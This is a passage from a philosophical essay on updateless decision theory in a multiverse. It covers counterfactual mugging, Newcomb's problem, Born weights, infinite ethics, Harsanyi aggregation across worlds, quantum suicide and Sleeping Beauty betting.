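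An updateless agent can't use Lewis's reply unchanged. When it pays Omega, it gives up $100 in the world it lives in for the sake of another, so its aims aren't limited to its own world. Cresswell's reply won't help either if the agent thinks of other worlds as places where things happen to people, which is how the strong version of the concern reading describes them.

Some philosophers have suggested another defence of Lewis, based on Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box. If it expects you to take an open box containing $1,000 as well, it leaves the closed box empty. Lewis would take both, because his choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. He could likewise argue that saving the child in the lake leaves one more child alive, whatever his counterpart does. But an updateless agent takes only the closed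 box, since that policy earns $1 million. It can't dismiss a counterpart merely because neither can causally affect the other.

### One procedure in many places

The updateless reply is that the agent is a decision procedure that runs in many places. It returns the same output everywhere it receives the same observation, so its choice determines what happens in all those places.

Suppose that the worlds where your procedure runs beside such a lake have a combined caring weight of 0.03. In other worlds, people who resemble you use different procedures. Some of them save the child, in worlds with a weight of 0.02, and others walk past, in worlds with a weight of 0.01. If a rescue is worth 1 and a drowning 0, these invented weights give:

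| Worlds | If you save the child | If you walk past |
|---|---|---|
| Your procedure runs (0.03) | 0.03 | 0 |
| Lookalikes who save the child (0.02) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lookalikes who walk past (0.01) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Whatever you do, somebody saves a child and somebody else lets one drown. The counterpart argument also assumes that the people who resemble you would change places if you changed your mind, as Roz and Lisa would. That assumption is false, because the lookalikes who walk past when you save the child would have walked past anyway.

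This reply doesn't give Roz a reason to save the child in front of her. If an updateless agent in her position cares equally about both children, no policy does better than any other, because one child will live whichever policy it follows. Lewis might think Roz should still look after the nearer child. The updateless agent could agree only if it cared more about that child.

The same reply applies to Knutzen's ratio. Some of your duplicates are only similar to you, but others run your procedure on the same observation, and those duplicates all help if you do. The laws of physics explain how many duplicates help, but that explanation includes what your procedure returns. Similarly, physics explains why calculators everywhere show 56 when someone enters 7 × 8, but the explanation depends on the fact that 7 × 8 is 56.

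It is hard to say how many decisions are linked in this way. Matolcsi imagines that when he takes an umbrella, he may be using roughly the same procedure as a businessman in Kuala Lumpur who puts on sunscreen. But he thinks people exaggerate the links on Earth. Someone who votes only because similar people will then vote too is probably linked to just a handful of others who reason in this unusual way. One of his readers doubted that anyone has a complete account of how such links work.

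### How a fixed object can depend on a choice

The fixed-set argument is harder to answer. If a world is the output of a program that takes no input, the program's code already determines everything that happens there, so it seems too late for anybody to choose.

The LessWrong post *Controlling Constant Programs* addresses this question with Vladimir Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem. The world is a short program that runs the agent's program as part of itself. If the agent returns 2, meaning it takes both boxes, the world returns 1,000. Otherwise it returns 1,000,000. Neither program takes any input, so each has only one possible output. But the agent doesn't know its own output until it has finished calculating. It can look for proofs of statements such as "if I return 1, the world returns 1,000,000" and "if I return 2, the world returns 1,000", and return the number with the better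 result. The world's output was always going to be 1,000,000, but only because the agent's calculation comes out as it does. Garrabrant finds this view beautiful and says he has the power to change "my own little piece of mathematics".

This dependence isn't causal, since nothing travels from the agent to the other places where its procedure runs. We also can't explain it by looking for a possible world in which the same procedure returns something else. If the procedure returns 1, there is no such world, just as there is none in which 7 × 8 is 57. To consider a different output, the agent has to reason about what would follow from something impossible.

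Ordinary logic isn't enough to work out what would happen if a procedure returned something different, because it counts every "if" statement with a false first half as true. Suppose the agent proved that it would not return 1. It could then also prove "if I return 1, the world returns 0", and take both boxes as a result. One repair is to make the agent immediately do anything it proves it won't do. If its proof system proves only truths, it will then never find such a proof. This works for small programs, but there is no agreed account of what else to hold fixed when we suppose a different output.

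A complete history already includes what the agent does, so if an updateless agent assigns its caring weights to complete histories, the weighted sum is the same for every policy and the fixed-set argument succeeds. The agent must therefore assign the weights in V to something from which its act still has to be computed, such as a program that runs the agent's procedure.

Suppose one program runs ordinary physics, including your procedure beside the lake. Two others run the same physics but override your act, one making you save the child and the other making you walk past. If each override takes 20 extra bits (an invented figure), each of these two programs has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Together, the three programs generate both a history with a rescue and one with a drowning, whatever your procedure returns. But the rescue gets about 99.9999 per cent of their combined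 weight if your procedure returns "save", and about 0.0001 per cent if it returns "walk past".

The agent can therefore accept that the set of histories is the same whatever it does, but it rejects the premise that only the set matters. This requires it to care about how histories come about, giving more weight to a history that follows from simple laws and its own decision than to the same history produced by an override. Some weights can't meet this requirement. If someone gave half their concern to the most dramatic complete history, for example, their choices couldn't change that history or its weight. Lewis's worlds are also complete histories, and he gave them no weights that a choice could shift, so it makes sense that he conceded the argument against utilitarians who count every world.

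### Deciding in a quantum multiverse

A decision need not split a quantum world into equal branches, one for each option, as people sometimes imagine. The Kurzweil Library's *Taming the Multiverse* quotes David Deutsch as saying that other universes exist in exactly the same sense as the one we see. If he is right, a branch in which you let the child drown would be fully real, but it wouldn't necessarily have as much Born weight as a branch in which you save the child.

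The weights depend partly on how Alice's brain reaches the decision. If she firmly intends to save the child, perhaps only a rare quantum accident would stop her, and the branches with a rescue might have a Born weight of 0.999999. If she is wavering and small disturbances in her brain could tip her either way, the figure might be 0.7. (Both numbers are invented.) She could also use Universe Splitter, a phone app described in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, which lets people take both options by basing a decision on a quantum random-number generator. Half the Born weight would then be on branches where the child drowns. If Alice cares about branches in proportion to their Born weight, firmly intending to save the child is worth almost twice as much as using the app.

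Knutzen includes the many-worlds interpretation among the theories on which every possible history occurs. But the claim that choices can't affect the proportions looks weakest for this interpretation, at least if we measure proportions by Born weight. The equations determine the weights in advance, but they do so through Alice's deliberation, much as they determine what a calculator shows. Almost all the branches in which she acts differently come from accidents in reaching or carrying out her decision. In a mathematical multiverse, by contrast, people who resemble her but use a different procedure may have a lot of weight, and her decision doesn't reduce it.

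### Infinite totals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result of the infinite-total argument "infinitarian paralysis". According to *On infinite ethics*, he thinks it is so absurd that anyone who ranks outcomes by adding up value must avoid it or give up that approach. The post's first answer is to count what an act adds instead of the total. If infinitely many people are at a welfare level of 1 and you raise ten of them to 2, you have added 10. Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* reaches a related conclusion. Under many ways of extending sums of value to infinite worlds, people who can affect only a finite part of the world can reason as if the rest didn't exist.

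This is a good answer for people who count only what they cause, but it fails for an updateless agent whose procedure runs in infinitely many places, because what that agent adds is also infinite. Suppose it is deciding whether to give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. Giving the money saves infinitely many lives and gives up infinitely many holidays, so the agent again can't subtract one from the other.

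Caring weights and a limit on value again make the sums finite. Suppose all the places where the agent faces this choice have a combined weight of 0.001, a life is worth 50, and a holiday is worth 1. Giving then gains 0.05 from the life and loses 0.001 from the holiday. These numbers are invented, but any finite numbers would allow the subtraction. The argument's false premise is that the relevant total is infinite. To reject it, the agent has to give some people less weight than others and accept that no outcome can be better than the limit on value allows.

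### An opponent with opposite values

An agent's choices may do no good overall, even if they matter in many worlds. Matolcsi imagines an "Anti-Me" who has the same weight as he does and always makes matching decisions, but has exactly opposite values. If Matolcsi picks up a $5 bill, Anti-Me picks one up too and uses it against everything Matolcsi wants. The two effects cancel, as would the effects of any other decision he could make.

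Let g be what an act gains in the agent's own world, k the opponent's weight divided by the agent's, and r how closely the opponent's acts follow the agent's, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the opponent does as much harm with each act as the agent does good, the agent's gain, measured in its own world's units, is

g × (1 − k·r)

Matolcsi's case has k = 1 and r = 1, which makes every gain zero. This exact tie is a very special case. Against a hypothetical weaker opponent with k = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the agent keeps 60 per cent of each gain and ranks its options as before. But if the opponent has more weight, with k = 1.5 and r = 1, a gain of g becomes a loss of half of g, and the agent should leave the money on the ground. Lewis doesn't face this problem, because he can ignore an opponent in another world.

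Matolcsi doesn't believe that everybody has an opponent of equal weight. He assumes that it is generally good when agents across the multiverse pursue their goals, and he admits that he needs this assumption to avoid paralysis. It seems plausible, since few goals are exact opposites, but it depends on which agents exist, how much weight they have and how their decisions are linked, and he has no way to check these things.

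The concern reading offers another solution. The agent could give 0.55 of its concern to its own world and 0.45 to the opponent's, and so keep about 18 per cent of each gain. The opponent could do the reverse, and both would have a reason to act. Believers in reality fluid can't use this solution, because two worlds can't each have more of it than the other. The agent would still pay Omega, since it could favour every world where somebody shares its values, including the heads world. But it would have to care a little less about ordinary people in the opponent's world.

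## Adding up value across worlds that all exist

An updateless agent adds up weighted values across worlds, so a gain in one world counts the same whatever happens in the others. People who believe that only one world is real have a good reason to evaluate policies this way, but it's not clear that the reason still applies if all the worlds exist.

### The independence axiom

The reason is an axiom of expected utility theory called independence. In the wording of *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. In symbols, for any probability p above zero,

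A is better than B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C

Suppose you would rather go to a concert than a film, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. On heads, the first wins you the concert and the second wins you the film. On tails, both win you the same dinner. You should prefer the first bet. If the coin lands heads, you won't get the dinner, so the dinner shouldn't affect how you compare the concert with the film. Dai gives this defence of independence in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. He writes that what you prefer in one possible world shouldn't depend on what occurs in another, and asks, "Why should it, if only one possible world is actual?"

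If both results of the toss happen, the dinner and the concert both exist. People often care how things that exist together combine, as when they choose a wine to go with the food. The usual defence gives them no reason to stop caring about this when the things are in different worlds.

### Equality or a single masterpiece

Suppose two worlds each have a caring weight of 0.5. One policy produces a value of 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, written (10, 0). Another produces (5, 5). Both have a weighted sum of 5, so the updateless rule ranks them equally.

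Somebody who wants the worlds to be equally well off prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). No fixed weights fit these preferences. To rank (5, 5) above (10, 0), the first world's weight must be below a half, and to rank it above (0, 10), the second world's weight must be below a half, but the two weights must add up to one. Somebody else may want one masterpiece to exist somewhere and think two decent works are no substitute. This person prefers both (10, 0) and (0, 10) to (5, 5), which would require both weights to be above a half.

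We can try to save the sum by changing the values, for example by replacing each one with its square root. Then (10, 0) is worth 0.5 × 3.16 = 1.58 and (5, 5) is worth 2.24, so the sum now favours equality. This describes somebody who thinks a world's first few units of value matter most well, but not somebody who cares about the relation between the worlds.

For example, suppose a music lover thinks that one masterpiece is enough. She values (masterpiece, nothing) as highly as (masterpiece, masterpiece), which implies that a masterpiece in the second world adds no value. But she also prefers (nothing, masterpiece) to (nothing, nothing), which implies that it adds some. No choice of weights and values fits both preferences, because the value of a masterpiece in one world depends on whether the other has one.

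### Distribution between branches

Price uses preferences like these against Greaves's view that Alice should care about her successors in proportion to their Born weights. In *Decisions, Decisions*, he argues that a branching world gives people something new to care about, the whole collection of branches. He considers a rule for adding up what happens in the branches to be a preference about that collection, and he sees no reason why every rational person must share it.

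Price compares Alice's choice with leaving money to seven children. She could leave them $1,000 each, or give six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Nobody is worse off under the second plan, but many people would think it unjust. Price suggests that somebody who thinks about branches in this way might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level just to give others a modest benefit. She might also play lotteries, accepting a small loss for most of her successors to ensure that one wins the jackpot. Kent likewise describes a "future self elitist", who cares about his best successor. In a many-worlds universe, he knows that his best possible future self will exist, which he could not know in a single world.

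In a panel discussion, Greaves replied to Price that Alice's successors are all Alice, whereas the children are different people. We do accept suffering for our own later benefit that we would not impose on others. But somebody who goes to the dentist will enjoy having healthy teeth, while a successor who suffers for another branch gets nothing in return. In this respect, Alice's successors are more like the children. Price's own answer is that decision theory concerns whatever matters to the agent when she chooses, whether or not the people affected are her.

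Greaves also grants that any ranking of whole multiverses could be self-consistent. But she points out that someone in a single world could just as consistently rank gambles arbitrarily, and we still require gamblers to follow the axioms if these seem intuitive and give sensible advice. Price replies that the cases differ, because a gambler in a single world has no collection of real outcomes to care about. This seems right, since independence is intuitive for ordinary gambles largely because only one outcome will happen.

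In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), Wallace replies that Alice can address Price's concern by changing her utilities. If she counts bad outcomes as much worse and good ones as less valuable, she will reject most of the trades that trouble Price while still adding up utility by Born weight. This works if she refuses to let successors suffer, just as the square roots worked for (5, 5), but it can't accommodate the music lover.

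Papineau and Rowe agree with Wallace about Price, but describe a different problem in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023). Two patients face a week of pain, one at level 6 and the other at level 4, and there is only one dose of a drug that would stop it. Giving the dose to the patient in more pain relieves 6 units. A lottery that gives her a 60 per cent chance and the other patient 40 per cent relieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units on average. Papineau and Rowe see little point in the lottery if there is only one world, because a chance of relief is worth nothing to someone who doesn't get the drug. But if there are many worlds and a quantum device runs the lottery, both patients have successors who get relief, and Papineau and Rowe think this fairness can be worth the loss of 0.8 units.

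Within each branch, the dose would do more good for the patient in more pain, so the case for the lottery depends on comparing branches. Changing the value assigned to pain relief can't reproduce that case. But the patient who loses could still object that the relief went to someone in another branch, whom she will never become. If the two patients instead took turns receiving a weekly dose for a year, each would get relief in some weeks.

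### From people to worlds

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, the value of an outcome for a group must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Mongin's (1994) version of the theorem, the individuals and an impartial observer all rank gambles by expected utility, and the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. The observer's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. To make all the weights positive, we can also assume that the observer prefers anything that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

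We can see how this works if we put worlds in place of people. A coin toss decides between two outcomes, and we compare two prospects:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite fortunes | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Shared fortunes | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |

In both prospects, each world has an even chance of getting 10. If we must be indifferent overall whenever the prospects are equally good for each world, these two are equally good. Write W(a, b) for the overall value of an outcome. Since we rank gambles by expected utility, it follows that

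W(10, 0) + W(0, 10) = W(10, 10) + W(0, 0)

Rearranging this gives W(10, 0) − W(0, 0) = W(10, 10) − W(0, 10). Raising the first world from 0 to 10 adds the same value whether the second has 0 or 10, so the values of the worlds add up.

The assumption about overall gambles carries over fairly well. If we don't know which collection of worlds exists, only one of the possible collections is real, so the usual defence of independence applies to gambles over collections. (If every possible world exists, there is only one collection, and we can be uncertain only about things like what follows from a policy.) The assumption about indifference is much less secure. The egalitarian prefers shared fortunes because they guarantee that the worlds are equal, and the music lover prefers opposite fortunes because they guarantee that one world has a masterpiece. Both would reject the assumption, so the theorem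 gives them no independent reason to add up value across worlds.

The assumption is easier to defend for people, who have interests of their own. According to *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the theorem leads to a utilitarian ethics once we accept that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Somebody who cares only about people's wellbeing could apply the theorem directly to everyone in all the worlds, then group the people by world to get a sum over worlds. This doesn't help with the music lover, who values masterpieces for more than the pleasure they give.

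In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong user warns against relying on intuitions about equality here. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than a rich one, which is a good reason to share money evenly, but utilities already account for this. Intuitions about sharing money may explain some of the appeal of (5, 5), but they don't explain the objection to giving six children an extra $100, because nobody else would benefit from withholding the money.

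Economists also dispute what Harsanyi's sum measures. One of Amartya Sen's main objections, according to Mongin (2010), was that the weights can't be determined independently of the utilities. This is the same freedom to rescale that an updateless agent has. Sen and John Weymark also argued that the utilities in the theorem, which represent preferences between gambles, need not measure wellbeing. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "wellbeing" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could conflict with.

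### Caring about excluded worlds

Dai raised the independence problem for uncertainty about where you are in a world. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you both press C.

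Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and it is equally likely to be either. If you both press A, there is an even chance that both of you are immune or neither is. If you both press C, exactly one of you is immune. The average number of immune people is one in each case, but you prefer C. Vaccine A is worth more to you if your copy gets B, so we can't give it a utility in one room alone and multiply this by a weight on that room. We could give a utility to the joint result instead, but the joint result is the same in both rooms, so the weights on the rooms wouldn't affect your choice.

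One of Dai's readers replied that independence fails for ordinary uncertainty too, because agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose two agents live in equally weighted worlds, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Both do better if each works for the other. But an agent can still add up value across worlds here, since the weighted sum is 3 for the policy of trading and 1 for the policy of not trading. Adding also works in counterfactual mugging, because although the payoff in the heads world depends on the agent's policy, ten thousand dollars there has the same value whatever happens in the tails world.

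Updatelessness is a bigger problem for one of the standard arguments for independence. Suppose the music lover will find a masterpiece for free in the tails world and could pay for one in the heads world. Before the toss, she holds a contract to buy one if the coin lands heads. She thinks one masterpiece across both worlds is enough, so she pays a broker a small fee to cancel the contract. The coin lands heads. If she now stops caring about the tails world, she wants a masterpiece in this one and pays the broker another fee to restore the contract. She then has the same contract she started with and has paid two fees.

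This can't happen if she is updateless. After seeing heads, she still counts the masterpiece in the tails world, so she leaves the contract cancelled. The argument works only against agents that stop caring about worlds once they have ruled them out. Some people on LessWrong have concluded that updateless agents have no good reason to maximize expected utility. Their objection to this argument for independence is fair, but it doesn't show that adding up value across worlds is a mistake. Dai's original theory already treated the weighted sum as a special case.

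Weights can also seem to fit an updateless agent too easily, because an agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence may never face a second choice that could conflict with the first. Suppose an egalitarian chooses once between (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), and picks (5, 5). Equal weights give all three options the same sum, so they are consistent with her choice but don't explain why she made it.

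### Consistency between successors

Wallace's assumption of consistency between Alice and her successors includes a version of independence for branches, as Mandolesi points out in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018). He describes three bets on a measurement whose two results have equal Born weights:

- Bet A pays Alice $1,000 on up and costs her $100 on down.
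- Bet B pays her $1,000 on up and nothing on down.
- Bet C is the same as B, except that her successor who sees down then plays A.

If Alice would rather play A than do nothing, consistency requires her to prefer C to B. Adding up the payoffs by Born weight gives the same ranking, with B worth $500 and C worth $725. But B already gives her a successor with $1,000, and the additional play of A in C creates another like that and one who loses $100. According to Mandolesi, nothing in many-worlds physics makes it unreasonable for Alice to think the additional winner isn't worth the loss, unless she already accepts something like the Born rule.

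In *Has the Born rule been proven?*, Finkelstein (2009) describes an Egalitarian who prefers an equal split of Born weight between $2 and $3 to one between $1 and $4. He wants his successors' successors to do equally well, much as a grandfather might want his grandchildren to. His immediate successors don't share this aim, because each cares only about his own successors. Finkelstein argues that this kind of conflict isn't irrational. Someone who follows the Born rule also cares about weights that his successors ignore. Wallace allows that isolated conflicts may be rational, but says agency would be impossible if they were widespread, because people branch all the time.

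Wallace's worry is reasonable for agents whose successors each care only about their own branch. An updateless egalitarian avoids it because his successors still care about all the branches and carry out the policy he chose, so they don't undo each other's work. Consistency over time is therefore a much weaker reason for updateless agents to add up value across branches than it is for agents that update.

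### Quantum suicide

In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a quantum measurement with two equally weighted results kills the experimenter on one result and leaves him unharmed on the other. Some people have argued that if many worlds exist, he has nothing to fear, because he will only experience surviving. Mallah (2009) argues in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that they confuse the total amount of conscious life with its distribution among the survivors.

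Suppose the experimenter's life is worth 10, and a prize for taking part would raise it to 12. If he takes part, the weighted total falls from 10 to 0.5 × 12 = 6, although the average among his surviving successors rises from 10 to 12. Anyone who adds up value should therefore refuse, just as if there were only one world and a 50 per cent chance of death. The grief of everyone who loses him is a further reason to refuse.

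Maximizing the average also leads to bad choices about the other branch. Suppose his successor there could live, with a life worth 5. This would raise the total from 6 to 8.5 but lower the average among survivors from 12 to 8.5. Someone maximizing the average would prefer that this successor die, although his life is worth living and doesn't affect the other successor. This happens because the average rescales the weights among the survivors, and which successors survive depends on the policy. An updateless agent keeps its weights fixed, so a death in one branch can't make another branch count for more.

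According to Mallah, Tappenden has defended the rescaling by arguing that a person's expectations should follow the branches where he survives. Mallah replies that nothing in one branch increases the amount of consciousness in another. If the unlucky successors took several minutes to die, everybody would agree that the experiment had been bad for them, and the survivors would end up in the same state as if the deaths had been instant. This is a strong argument that the survivors gain nothing from the deaths. Mallah admits that it can't prove everyone must value the total, since he doesn't think there is a correct utility function. Price counts this kind of gamble as one possible way to trade quantity of life for quality.

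### Duplicate experiences

Mallah suggests asking people whether they would rather relive exactly the same moments or die. He has discussed the question with many defenders of quantum suicide and concluded that they do want more conscious life in total. Their answers are some evidence that a repeated experience has value. But people might choose to relive their lives because they fear death, which wouldn't show whether they value a copy of themselves having the same experience somewhere else.

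Many people doubt that filling the universe with computers that all run the same perfect day would be much better than running it once. If duplicates add nothing, the value of an experience in one world depends on whether it also occurs in another, so we can't value each world separately and add up the results. On this view, quantum suicide might be harmless whenever an identical successor survives. In a multiverse where every experience occurs somewhere, no choice would add any value, and the argument that nobody can improve a fixed set of worlds would succeed.

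It is also hard to believe that duplicate suffering doesn't matter. A pig on a factory farm wants its pain to stop, whether or not another pig feels exactly the same pain. A less extreme view would gradually reduce the value of an experience as similar ones become more common. This avoids a sudden drop in value when two slightly different experiences become identical, but it still makes the value of what happens in one world depend on what happens in the others.

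### The case for adding

Supporters of adding can point out that worlds don't interact, so nothing that happens in another world makes your life better or worse. That is a good reason to judge each life separately, and it makes adding natural for somebody who cares only about how people's lives go for them. The egalitarian and the music lover can agree with all of this and still reject adding, because they also care about how the worlds compare.

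Ordinary prudence gives a more practical reason to add value by Born weight. Papineau and Rowe note that believers in many worlds usually think their theory makes no difference to how we should live. Adding by Born weight has this result, whereas someone who cared only about their best successor would spend their savings on quantum lottery tickets. Most of us would see this as a reason to reject that preference, although our ideas about prudence developed among people who assumed there was only one world.

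Even an egalitarian can use something close to a weighted sum if her choices affect only a small part of the multiverse. Suppose she values the weighted average m of all the worlds minus k times their variance, which measures how unequal they are. A small increase in the value u of one world then improves her total in proportion to

c(w) · [1 − 2k(u − m)]

With k = 0.02, a world 10 units below the average counts for 1.4 times its caring weight, and one 10 units above counts for 0.6 times. For everyday decisions, she can use these adjusted weights and add up value as usual. But she has to know how the other worlds are doing to calculate the weights, and if her decision procedure runs in enough places to change the average noticeably, the weights will change with her policy.

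## Sleeping Beauty and other puzzles about one's own location

A person can know everything about a world except where she is in it, or what day it is. Philosophers disagree about how this kind of uncertainty should affect her beliefs, and their standard example has been Sleeping Beauty since a 2000 paper by Adam Elga.

On Sunday, researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin fell heads, they don't wake her again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her a second time on Tuesday. Beauty knows the procedure, but nobody tells her what day it is, and the two wakings feel the same. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

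Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking up tells her nothing new about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) traces the two answers to two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should give each world its ordinary probability, then reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, given what you know. SSA gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings. SIA gives her a credence of 1/3 in each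 of the three possible wakings.

Both rules have an awkward consequence. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. On SSA, her credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although they were going to wake her on Monday however the coin fell. On SIA, it rises to 1/2, which sounds right, but only because it had dropped to 1/3 when she woke up. Beauty can't give the intuitive answer of 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns the day if she also updates in the usual way.

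### Betting at each waking

An updateless Beauty can decide how to bet without either rule. Suppose that at each waking she may take a bet that wins $2 if the coin fell heads and loses $1 if it fell tails. She gives each world a weight of one half. The policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × ($1 + $1) = $0, so she is indifferent, as someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads would be about a single such bet. Matolcsi does this calculation in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. It uses the weights on the two worlds and the number of bets in each, and Beauty never has to estimate the probability that today is Monday.

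People with different credences can assign the same expected value to a bet. A halfer who realizes that she will make the same choice at both tails wakings calculates 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $2 = $0. A thirder who considers only the bet in front of her calculates 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = $0. The post *Anthropics* makes the general point that SIA and one version of SSA can each lead to the policy that is best in advance when paired with the right decision theory. We therefore can't work out Beauty's credence from her bets unless we know how she thinks her choices are linked.

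The wrong pairing costs Beauty money. A thirder who also counts both tails bets calculates 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $2, an expected loss of about 67 cents, so she refuses unless heads pays $4. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her stakes. Rachael Briggs described a pair of bets that exploits this mistake, and Anthony DiGiovanni discusses them in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. With round numbers, the Sunday bet pays Beauty $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails. The second bet, which she can take at every waking, costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails.

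| Bets accepted | Heads world | Tails world | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet only | $17 | −$14 | $1.50 |
| Waking bet only | −$19 | $12 | −$3.50 |
| Both | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The thirder who counts both tails wakings takes the Sunday bet. When she wakes up, she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she takes that too and loses $2 overall, whether the coin landed heads or tails. An updateless Beauty takes only the Sunday bet.

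But keeping a credence of one half wouldn't by itself make Beauty updateless. DiGiovanni imagines ten people in a room with their eyes closed. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one person at random if it falls heads, or on all ten if it falls tails. Everyone with a jacket can accept a deal that, in one version, pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose you find that you have a jacket, don't change your credence in heads, and care only about your own money. The deal seems to be worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the toss you had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a jacket on heads, so a policy of accepting was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 25 cents. The updateless agent refuses because it still counts the heads worlds in which somebody else got the jacket.

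### Bets with chocolate

The figure of 1/3 depends on the assumption that losing a dollar twice is twice as bad as losing it once. This is reasonable for money, but Matolcsi gives an example with prizes whose values may not add up. At each waking, Beauty chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin fell heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random number generator, run afresh each time, produces a number below p. We can define her probability of heads as the value of p at which she has no preference between the bets.

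If she bets on the coin, she has a 1/2 chance of eating one piece of chocolate. If she bets on the generator, she expects p pieces in the heads world and 2p in the tails world. If two pieces are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when

1/2 = (p + 2p) / 2

so p is 1/3. But on tails she might eat the same chocolate twice, have exactly the same experience both times, and forget the first. Suppose she thinks this is no better than having the experience once. Then all that matters in the tails world is whether she gets any chocolate, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². She is now indifferent when

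1/2 = (p + 2p − p²) / 2

which means that 3p − p² = 1, and p is about 0.382. If she thinks the second experience adds half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's own view is somewhere in this range.

We can also get the halfer's answer. If the generator runs only once and the researchers use the same number on both days, Beauty gets chocolate either at every waking or never. If she thinks duplicate pleasures add nothing, the bet on the generator is worth p in both worlds, and she is indifferent when p is 1/2. The "probability" has moved from 1/3 to 1/2 without any new information about the coin, because of what she thinks about duplicate pleasures and how the researchers run the generator.

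One reader of *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that no human could have exactly the same experience twice, because a theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfect copying. He thought that if the two experiences differ at all, they fairly clearly count double, as they would if two people ate the chocolate. The theorem may not help him, since two experiences could feel the same even if the atoms in Beauty's brain were arranged slightly differently. His point about counting double is stronger, because most people probably would count both pleasures, which makes the answer 1/3 again. But this supports Matolcsi's diagnosis, because the reader defends 1/3 with a claim about what is valuable.

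Matolcsi also tries the prize from his rain example, a happy planet that appears far away. He thinks two such planets are worth twice as much as one, so he again arrives at 1/3.

### Agents who share a world but not a goal

Armstrong builds his anthropic decision theory on this kind of dependence. He describes it as a version of updateless decision theory, and it uses only the probabilities that an outsider would give to each world. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and Armstrong asks for the highest price x that she should pay.

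If she cares about her total gain across wakings, buying is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should pay up to about 67p, as a thirder would. If she treats the two tails wakings as two people and cares about their average gain, buying is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, so she should pay up to 50p, as a halfer would.

Selfish agents are harder to describe, because they have to decide who counts as "me". Armstrong uses a variant in which there is no Beauty on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin falls heads and two identical people in separate rooms if it falls tails. The two possible people are called Beauty and Snow White. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a heads world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever exists in the heads world, since that person has exactly her mind,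 but in the tails world she cares only about herself.

| World and its weight | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

Armstrong needs a further principle for the selfish agents, because they never had a common plan. He assumes that people who face the same linked choices with the same payoffs should decide alike, however the situation came about. He admits that causal decision theorists could object, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

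The theory also explains an old difficulty with SSA. To apply that rule, you have to choose a reference class, the group of observers you might have been, and a larger group can change the answer. Armstrong finds the same effect in an agent who cares about the average gain of everyone, including n people outside the experiment. She should pay up to (2 + 2n) / (4 + 3n) pounds, which is 50p if n is zero, about 65p if n is ten, and almost 67p if n is the population of the Earth. Her price changes because the average she cares about depends on which strangers we include, so we don't have to explain why a credence would depend on them.

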